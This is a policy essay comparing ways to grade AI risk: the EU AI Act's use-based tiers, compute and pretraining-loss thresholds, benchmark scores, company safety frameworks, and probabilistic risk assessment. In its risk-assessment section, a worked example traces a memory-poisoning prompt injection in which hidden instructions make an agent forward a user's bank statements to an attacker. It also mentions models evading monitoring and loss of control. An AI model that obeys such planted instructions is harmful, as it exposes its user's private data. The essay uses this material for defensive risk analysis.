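Grading uses requires someone to decide which are riskier, and the EU's experience with this is discouraging. The AI Act's drafters didn't sort uses by estimating the probability or severity of harm. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations, which included closed questions with suggested answers, and it acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council then added more bans and high-risk uses with little or no justification. The Act sets criteria for adding uses to the high-risk list later, but no official document explains how the original entries met them.

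The resulting classes look strange as a ranking of danger. A tool that detects duplicate records can be classed as high-risk because of the sector where people use it, and its provider then has to document why it should be exempt. The Act excludes military AI and leaves self-driving cars and aircraft largely to other laws. Some of these boundaries exist for legal reasons, but the boundaries have little to do with how much harm a system might cause.

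The tiers also leave out benefits. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the device's benefits outweigh it. Suppose an opaque diagnostic model catches more cancers than one whose reasoning doctors can follow. The extra accuracy could justify the opacity under the medical rules, but it is unclear whether it could under the AI Act. This is an objection to the duties attached to the tiers, since a measure of risk needn't include benefits. The omission matters most at the top of the scale, where the system may not be sold.

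The EU graded uses largely by negotiation, but that doesn't make uses the wrong thing to grade. A regulator could do better by collecting figures on how many people each use affects, how often the systems go wrong and how much harm their mistakes cause. The Commission can add, change and remove entries on the list, and providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, which should eventually supply some evidence. Most of it will come from uses already on the list, however. A dangerous use that the drafters overlooked will produce fewer reports, so the omission will be hard to correct.

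Agents create a different problem. Meyers and colleagues expect a general-purpose agent to move between high-risk and ordinary uses as its tasks change. A user might have the agent book a flight and then shortlist job applicants. If the grade follows the task, the duties change between the two, but somebody must do several of them, such as testing and documentation, in advance. If the provider prepares for the strictest use, the high-risk duties also apply to flight bookings. Either way, much of the risk comes from the permissions and goals that the deployer chooses, so Meyers and colleagues put more weight on monitoring agents after release.

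### When many employers rely on similar models

A harm can also come from many uses together, and grading them one by one will miss it. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesized that systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to fail the same people. An applicant whom one company's software wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if the software there makes the same mistake.

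Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even between models from different companies.

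The same researchers simulated a job market in which 20 firms each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3%. The gap overstates the harm, because firms with good judgment would also agree with one another, and some of the excluded applicants were presumably a poor match for the job.

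In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) try to separate good judgment from shared bias. They gave ten models pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, and varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest race, gender and age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training when developers shape how a model responds to requests. The share of candidates rejected by all the models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after.

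Much of this growing agreement probably comes from the models getting better at assessing skills and degrees, which employers would welcome. But the post-trained models were also 3.6% less likely to choose older candidates, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten. The share of candidates rejected by all ten ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the demographic group. These were all fairly small models with downloadable parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the products that employers buy.

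These results count against grading each hiring product separately, because 20 firms could each pass an audit while all 20 reject the same people. They don't support grading each model separately either, since the simulated firms drew on a range of models, and Bone and colleagues conclude that evaluating individual models is not enough. A regulator would have to examine hiring as a whole. Because hiring is a use, a use-based scale could capture this harm if it graded a whole sector's reliance on AI as well as the products in it.

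The objection is stronger when the flaw is in one model, since only the provider can repair it for everyone. The deployer who discovers the flaw may not know who else is affected. Meyers and colleagues point to a gap in the AI Act. The provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities, but has no specific duty to warn the companies that build on the model. A duty to warn them would be compatible with grading by use.

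### Harm that nobody can undo

Regulators who grade uses often have to wait until a use exists. This is tolerable where people can find and correct mistakes, as when an employer reconsiders a rejected applicant. But nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, or the parameters of the protein-design model after people have downloaded them.

Wang and colleagues raise this objection themselves and largely accept it. Their comparison is with nuclear power, where regulators control access to materials and set detailed safety procedures for plants, because a meltdown is too severe and lasting to deal with afterwards. They think that the most catastrophic risks of general-purpose AI, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over advanced systems, may need early technical rules of the same kind. They would allow a rule based on a technical property if it meets three conditions:

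1. Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and it is attributable to the technology itself.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it does, for example to innocent uses.

They think a rule requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people made without consent might qualify, because the technology makes such images cheaply and in such numbers that they are hard to detect and remove. For the third condition, they cite facial recognition, which some American state and local governments have banned, having judged that its dangers far outweigh its benefits.

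The protein-design model would probably meet the first condition once anyone could download it, since a rule about use is hard to enforce against an anonymous downloader. It would meet the second if there were good evidence that it could propose a working toxin. The third is difficult, because a restriction would also slow down laboratories looking for drugs.

The second condition is hard to apply. Wang and colleagues want the danger to be evidence-based, but they also say that catastrophic harms have little or no history from which to estimate a probability. They don't say how much evidence is enough, so people who accept all three conditions could disagree about almost every case. The Knight essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous damage by acting against its makers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether its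 true probability is above zero. A regulator who agreed would be unlikely to find this risk plausible enough for a technical rule, while one who expected such an AI soon would think the condition easily met.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help. The dispute is narrower than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already made exceptions. But any exception is a problem for a single scale of uses. If a regulator restricts the protein-design model before anyone has used it, there is no use to grade, so the restriction has to rest on a second assessment, of what the model could do.

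Wang and colleagues would keep such restrictions rare by first looking for other places to intervene. They describe a "risk chain", the sequence of steps from a harmful intention to harm. For a biological weapon, it runs from an idea to genetic data, then to a live organism that someone has to grow, test and release. Suppliers can screen orders for biological materials, and governments can license laboratories, without anyone restricting a model. AI could weaken these barriers by merging several steps into one, finding a route through materials that nobody controls, or making each step cheaper. A regulator must find out what the models can do to learn whether AI has weakened the barriers, even if the resulting rules cover only orders and laboratories.

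Some prominent critics of model-level safety also want to measure capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore favour a broad set of defences centred on the resilience of society, with alignment (training models to behave as intended) as only one part. They also plan to test agents regularly on long, open-ended tasks, including AI research, to get early warning.

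## The case for grading capabilities

The provider of a general-purpose model can't list all its uses before release, but it can learn a good deal about what the model can do. Supporters of grading by capability argue that a model's abilities limit the harm its skill can add, whatever anyone builds on it. If a model can't find a flaw in a bank's software, for example, no customer can use it to find one. A regulator that knows this limit can set duties before the first sale.

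Grading capabilities only covers harm that takes skill to cause. A hiring tool hurts applicants through its mistakes, and a weak model hurts patients when it gives bad medical advice. A model's capabilities can also increase after release, when somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools. The argument for grading capabilities is strongest for crime and for AI that escapes human control, where causing harm takes skill and the damage may be too large to wait for it to happen before acting.

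It also needs a way to measure capability, and each of the measures on offer misses something.

### Counting training operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common estimate for language models is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program corrects it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 10^25 operations.

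More compute has generally produced more capable models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes this relationship as a solid empirical trend rather than a strict law. Compute also has the practical advantage that a developer can calculate it before training starts, while any test of ability needs a model to test.

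Three compute thresholds matter most in Europe and California (South Korea has one as well):

| Operations | Where the line comes from | What changes above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines, 2025 | The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can also generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The provider then owes the AI Act's basic duties on documentation, information for customers, copyright and training content. |
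| 10^25 | EU AI Act | The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53, passed in 2025 | The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. If its revenue is above $500 million a year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework. |

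The lines aren't equally firm, and the 10^23 line is only an indication. Under the guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training took ten times that much compute. The guidelines also treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a hiring tool by writing a page of instructions uses no training compute, so it has no duties as a model provider.

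The 10^25 line creates a presumption that a provider can contest by arguing that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the line. Vanschoren (2025) explains in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that the Commission must then find the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, and the number of users. The annex also lists a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, which come closest to describing the agent. The criteria have no assigned weights, so a model with modest test results and many tools could fall on either side.

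California's SB 53 includes its threshold in the definition of a frontier model and has no equivalent procedure for a dangerous model below it. The choice of definition matters beyond California. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### Too low and too high

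Critics say the European threshold covers too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have duties for systemic risk. Their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models could be above 10^25 within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider other measures, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

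California's compute threshold has the opposite problem. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, the compute figure includes later stages of training as well as the first. SB 53 counts compute the same way, so its definition of a frontier model excludes those Claude models.

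Anthropic says most of its Claude models in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a frontier model, so a model below that threshold needs none. Anthropic is presumably still subject to the law, since its other models may exceed the threshold. In the same news report, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. He added that since June Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which would probably cover more of its own models.

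David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is too low. In remarks covered by EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it could burden smaller developers and help richer competitors, and put it about 100 times below the leading models. Kaplan's disclosure a few days later weakens that comparison, because some leading models turned out to need less than a tenth of the compute Sacks had implied. The worry about cost is fair, but a revenue condition like California's addresses it better than a higher compute threshold would.

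The complaints about Europe and California have different causes. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford 10^25 operations, including developers whose models are nowhere near the frontier. As algorithms improve, a given capability takes fewer operations. If the requirement halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in one year would take 2.5 × 10^25 two years later and be just as dangerous. No single threshold fixes both problems, because raising it excludes some efficient, dangerous models along with the unremarkable ones, and lowering it brings in both kinds.

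### Pretraining loss

A measure that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 would take better algorithms into account. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it hasn't seen. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i, the loss over N tokens is

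L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

and perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. More compute and better pretraining algorithms both lower the loss, so a developer can't avoid a limit on it just by becoming more efficient.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached some milestone. The commitment would be voluntary. No duty under the AI Act or SB 53 depends on a model's loss or perplexity.

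The published numbers suggest that the measure picks up something compute might miss. OpenAI released figures for 13 models tested on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

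Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that other measures of capability did not speed up as much. Much of the earlier progress barely showed up in the loss. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, though they were released almost three years apart.

Kaplan welcomes the proposal but finds three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. It doesn't register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results. Kaplan compares models using an Anthropic index that combines various capability tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, as Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137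 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. (The tests were not run in quite the same way for every model, and the two companies measure loss on different data.)

The second drawback is that developers can game the measure. They could change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no disadvantage to themselves. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

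Kaplan also worries that limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers perplexity. Dividing total loss by characters instead of tokens would remove that distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set. They support a limit on loss as one measure among several.

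Kaplan proposes tracking loss, along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki also wanted other measurements alongside perplexity. Both are looking only at frontier language models, and neither would rely on one number even for that group, which is much narrower than what a single risk scale would have to cover.

### One score from many tests

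Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure the finished model and so include the effects of reinforcement learning. The difficulty is combining them. Hobbhahn and colleagues developed a method for this in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, to help identify the high-impact capabilities in the AI Act. The method is a proposal by outside experts and doesn't affect anyone's legal duties unless the Commission adopts it.

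Their worked example uses four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert over half an hour), the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The regulator keeps a table with a row for each of 30 or more models and a column for each benchmark, then does the following:

1. It rescales each column by subtracting the average score and dividing by the spread, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores happen to vary more.
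2. It applies principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the first combination can serve as a measure of general capability.
3. It uses the weights from that combination to score any new model.

With scores written as fractions, the result was

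score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The cut-off is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration, which put the cut-off at 0.99. A new model that gets 66% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA-diamond, 55% on MATH and 85% on HumanEval would score about 0.79, below the cut-off. Ten more percentage points on GPQA-diamond would raise its score to 1.11, above the cut-off, with no change in its other abilities.

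To save money, the method screens models first. A model needs no further tests if it scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, or if it scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond and below 45% on MATH. These percentages are illustrative. Only the remaining models take the expensive tests, which would include agent tasks such as fixing real software.

In Stevens's terms, the result is at best an interval scale. A score of zero means average results for the table, not zero capability, let alone zero risk, and a model that scores 2 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 1. The weights may also matter less than they seem to. In a simpler version of the method, each of the four benchmarks received a weight of about a quarter, so an ordinary average would have worked nearly as well. The choice of benchmarks matters more. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that a set made up only of mathematics tests would be insufficient.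 Coding tests don't usefully measure capability in biology.

Grading capabilities offers some protection against cheating that grading by loss lacks. Customers see benchmark results, so a company that deliberately scores badly makes its product look worse. If the regulator gets a substantially better result using the company's stated procedure, the regulator's result counts. Hidden test questions would also help.

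Hobbhahn and colleagues want the benchmarks and the cut-off updated every six months, partly because models soon get nearly everything right on older tests. The cut-off would also rise as the best models improve, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A model could therefore lose its high-impact status without changing. A rising cut-off makes sense if the aim is to find models whose abilities are new and poorly understood, but as a measure of danger it has the same fault as the moving zero described earlier, because a model that loses the status is no safer than before.

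### Tests for dangerous skills

A model can also do poorly on general tests and still have one dangerous skill. Vanschoren gives the example of biology, where a test of general reasoning might not reveal that a model can supply dangerous information but a test designed for that purpose would. The study therefore proposes two triggers for the systemic-risk class, one based on general capability and one based on tests for specific harms. The tests for specific harms are less mature. Those that measure a model's ability to attack computers are fairly well developed, but those for harmful manipulation are at an early stage.

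AI companies have built their safety frameworks around particular skills. In the versions that were in force in late 2025, the domains and levels were these:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each had a "high" threshold, which required safeguards before release, and a "critical" one, which required safeguards during development as well.
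- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and explored levels for models that might undermine human control.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and AI research, linked to a numbered series of safeguards called AI Safety Levels.

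None of the three combined its domains into one score. Anthropic's levels looked most like a single scale, but a model could move up by crossing a threshold in either domain, even if it was harmless in the other. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a weapons threshold, so in May 2025 it applied its level 3 safeguards regardless of the model's results in AI research.

A company that bases a model's overall grade on its most worrying domain doesn't need a common unit across domains. It only has to order the levels within each domain and judge which thresholds call for similar safeguards. However, a model just below the threshold in three domains gets the same treatment as one just below it in a single domain, even though the first gives criminals three kinds of help.

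The EU's code of practice has a similar structure. In the version hosted by the Future of Life Institute, signatories commit to defining risk tiers, describing the safeguards for each tier, and estimating when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached. Vanschoren lists the four risks that signatories must always assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act's duties for models with systemic risk. It covers models rather than systems, but signatories are expected to consider, as far as they can foresee, the software around a model and the computing power available when people use it. This partly accounts for agents, whose dangers depend heavily on what they are connected to.

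California's SB 53 gives these thresholds legal force differently, by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, including the thresholds they set. Two companies with equally capable models can therefore have different legal duties if one sets a lower threshold. This lets the people who know most about the models write the tests, but it rewards vague or generous thresholds and makes a "high" rating at one company hard to compare with a "high" rating at another.

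### Narrow tools on a capability scale

The main objection to capability as a single scale is that measures of general ability reveal little about the risks of narrow tools. A laptop that performs a trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to reach 10^23 operations, so a hiring tool that a firm trains overnight falls far below every compute threshold. It also can't take an exam in science or programming. A scale of general capability would rank it at the bottom, alongside a spam filter, although it decides who gets a job interview. The protein-design model may rank there too, because it outputs only proteins and can't answer exam questions, however good it is at designing toxins.

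Supporters can reply that regulators should use tests for each domain. This works fairly well for the protein-design model. Biologists could check how often it proposes proteins with dangerous properties, and a higher success rate would mean a greater hazard. (How specialised biological models compare with general ones is a separate dispute.)

Capability grading suits the hiring tool less well, because the tool becomes safer as it gets better at ranking applicants. A regulator could instead count its errors and check whether they fall more heavily on some groups. That would be sensible, but it would measure failure, while the protein-design model's test measures success. Putting both results on one scale would require deciding how many unfair rejections are as bad as one workable toxin, which no capability test can determine.

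The regulator also has to choose which tests to run. It would test the hiring tool for fairness to applicants because it knows the tool is for hiring. When narrow tools are graded with domain-specific tests, the grading therefore still depends on their use. The regulator can't narrow the list of tests this way for a general-purpose model, and testing everything is expensive.

Staff of the EU's AI Office and the Joint Research Centre addressed the expense in a 2026 paper in *Science*, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, by Mougan, Morlock and colleagues. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises how they adapt the three steps by which EU law judges whether a measure is proportionate:

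1. Suitability: does the test provide enough information about a specific risk?
2. Necessity: is there a less demanding test that would provide comparable information?
3. Balancing: is the information worth the burden?

A test of weapons knowledge would fail the first step for the hiring tool, since the tool has no such knowledge. It would pass for the general-purpose model, and the regulator would then ask whether it could learn as much from a cheap set of questions as from a month-long laboratory trial with volunteers. If the questions show that the model knows very little, the trial is probably not worth its cost. If the model answers nearly all of them, the trial could show whether that knowledge helps a beginner, which the questions can't.

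Vanschoren similarly recommends reserving the more rigorous tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that providers intend for high-risk fields. A general capability score is useful for this even if it is a poor measure of risk, because it is only used to select models for closer examination. Considering the intended field also brings in specialised models that the score would miss, provided that someone declares the field honestly.

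## The case for one scale of expected harm

A system's use and a model's capabilities are both proxies for the harm that might result. A regulator could instead try to estimate that harm directly. A scale of expected harm could cover both the hiring tool and the protein-design model, because the score wouldn't depend on whether the harm comes from mistakes or from skill.

The usual measure is expected harm. An assessor lists the possible bad outcomes, multiplies the probability (p) of each by its severity (s), and adds the results:

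expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

A 1% chance of injuring 500 people and a certainty of injuring five both have an expected harm of five injuries. A scale like this has equal steps and a true zero, so a regulator could use it to decide whether a long inspection of the agent was worth ten short inspections of hiring tools. It also counts exposure, which use-based tiers and capability tests mostly leave out. (It assumes that different harms can share a unit, which is a dispute in itself.)

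### How nuclear and aviation engineers do it

Engineers call the method probabilistic risk assessment. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), it became prominent during the Apollo space programme. At a nuclear plant, engineers work out which sequences of events could damage the reactor core and how probable each sequence is. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures have separate causes, the plant will lose both pumps about once in 100,000 years. The engineers can then check whether a second backup would reduce the risk more than a better pump would.

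Some aviation rules require the probability of a catastrophic failure to stay below one in a billion per flight hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet that flew 100 million hours a year would average one such failure every ten years. The European think tank CFG compared AI with aviation and other industries, including food and drugs. It found that in those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and developers have to show that their products are safe enough.

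A scale for all of AI would have to cover much more than these limits do. Core damage means much the same thing at every nuclear plant, and engineers have records of how often pumps fail. Nobody can split a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can fail in ways its designers never considered, for instance by meeting its objective in an unexpected way.

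### Taking the agent through an assessment

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the method to AI anyway and turned it into a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. They choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to a precise answer about a minor danger. The assessment has roughly four stages, which the agent can illustrate.

To list hazards, assessors work through a catalogue with four main headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. Each heading is broken down in steps into individual hazards, but these are only examples, and assessors must add their own. To find them, they imagine one feature at a time at its highest plausible level, with the others unchanged, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They look for harm from incompetence, such as booking a flight for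 the wrong month, and from competence, such as carrying out a fraud well. They also consider features in pairs. An agent that reads strangers' emails is a modest hazard, and so is one that can pay bills, but an agent that does both might let a stranger spend the user's money.

**Tracing pathways.** Each pathway runs from a feature of the system to a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues give an example about a system that looks things up in stored documents, and it fits the agent with small changes:

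1. The agent reads incoming documents and keeps them for later.
2. An attacker can therefore send it a document that contains hidden instructions.
3. The agent files the document with the user's own papers.
4. Weeks later the user asks about an invoice, and the agent retrieves the document and follows the instructions.
5. The agent forwards the user's bank statements to the attacker.
6. The user loses private information.

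Assessors trace pathways in both directions. They ask what could follow from the agent's ability to store documents, and they also start from the stolen bank statements and ask what must have happened first. Working backwards can reveal routes that nobody thought of when working forwards.

A classical assessment would multiply the probabilities along the pathway. Suppose a million people use the agent. The assessor estimates that one user in ten will receive such a document in a year, that the agent will retrieve it in one case in ten, that it will then follow the instructions one time in a hundred, and that one forwarded message in five will get past the remaining safeguards. Each user's probability of becoming a victim that year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00002, so the expected number of victims is 20 a year.

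Each of those four guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If all were wrong in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as one victim every four years or as high as 1,620 a year. Independent errors would partly cancel, so a range of about 2 to 180 a year would be more typical. An exact probability would be misleading with so much uncertainty, and Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for broad bands instead, such as orders of magnitude. Standard tables describe each level of likelihood and severity so that assessors use the levels in the same way. Assessors also record their evidence, assumptions and doubts at every step.

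Assessors compare their estimates with whatever else they know, including benchmark scores and the results of red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. These tests give only a lower limit on what the model can do, because they can miss a dangerous ability. The workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. The estimates describe the likelihood and severity of harm in absolute terms, so an estimate of 20 victims a year doesn't fall when a competitor releases a worse agent. This avoids the shifting baseline of scales that compare a system with existing tools.

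The hiring tool could go through the same four stages. Wisakanto and colleagues designed the framework for advanced general-purpose AI, but they also describe a system whose biased medical diagnoses do small harms that add up, and that spread when other healthcare providers adopt similar models. The pathway is much the same if job applicants replace patients. Both of the paper's examples illustrate the method, and neither is a finished assessment with numbers.

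The two numbers would also rest on very different evidence. The hiring tool's developer can count its mistakes, so an estimate of 20,000 wrongly buried applicants a year might be off by a quarter. The agent's 20 victims come from four guesses about what attackers will do, and attackers, unlike a pump, learn. Once somebody finds hidden instructions that work, they can send them to every user, and the one-in-a-hundred step might become one in two within a week. Both systems can go on one scale, but a regulator who sees only the central estimates wouldn't know that the hiring tool's is close to a measurement and the agent's could be wrong by a factor of 80.

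### Tiers based on expected harm

Estimates of harm don't determine anyone's duties until somebody sets cut-offs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative took up this problem with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), proposes sorting advanced AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with the safeguards for each tier fixed in advance. (Wisakanto is one of the memo's 15 authors.) The tiers might be "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". Some safeguards would apply to every system in a tier, while others would aim to move a system to a lower tier. If no safeguard made the risk acceptable, the company shouldn't release the system.

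The sample grid has likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. An 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the insignificant harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. If the cut-off is a single amount of expected harm, a 5% chance of the serious harm must be worse than an 85% chance of the insignificant one, and a 1% chance of the serious harm must be less bad than a 95% chance of the insignificant one. The serious harm is then between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one. Anyone who draws such a grid implicitly commits to a ratio of this kind.

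Companies would assess a system repeatedly, starting with a forecast of its capabilities before training and continuing after release. Testing a model can't show how capable criminals are, so Caputo and colleagues want public bodies such as AI safety institutes to supply that information. With a shared scale, governments could see how much risk all the companies together impose on the public.

Caputo and colleagues don't expect to have numbers for everything. They recommend three methods, in order of preference:

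1. Where the data allow it, companies estimate the probability and severity of harm.
2. Where numbers are impossible, they describe representative scenarios. The top tier means that a scenario has fully come true, and lower tiers mean that parts of it have.
3. Where scenarios don't work either, they use capability levels.

Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity the best candidate for numerical estimates. People already report many attacks, there is a baseline from before AI, and small attacks on weak systems will probably come before large attacks on strong ones, which gives assessors a chance to correct their estimates. The harm from the agent forwarding bank statements could be estimated this way. Caputo and colleagues write that damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment seems "inherently qualitative". The hiring tool's main harm is discrimination, so it would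 probably get a scenario rather than a number. Its mistakes are among the easiest in AI to count, but it is hard to decide how bad each one is. If one system has an expected cost in money and the other has a scenario, they are not on the same scale unless somebody supplies a way to convert between the two.

In the memo, Caputo and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. There are no agreed criteria for when to use numbers and when to use scenarios. The severity of losing control of an AI is very hard to estimate because the possible outcomes differ so much. They would like regulators to weigh benefits against risks, but say that benefits are still too hard to measure. There is also no agreed way for a society to decide how much risk to accept. They suggest surveying the people affected or inferring the answer from risks that people already take. Until governments act, AI companies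 make this political choice themselves.

The proposal covers only advanced AI, so it doesn't rate narrow tools. The sample grid sorts chances of harm, but Caputo and colleagues don't use it to grade a real agent.

### Asking experts for the probabilities

Where no failure records exist, the probabilities have to come from somebody's judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), an MIT survey of 272 AI experts in 37 countries, collected such judgments using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The survey ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

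The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to weapons. Experts rated severity only in areas they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, up to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

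The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030, assuming that companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks. When they assumed practical, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. On its summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team notes that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance over five years intolerable. The five risks with the highest average severity, without new measures, were these:

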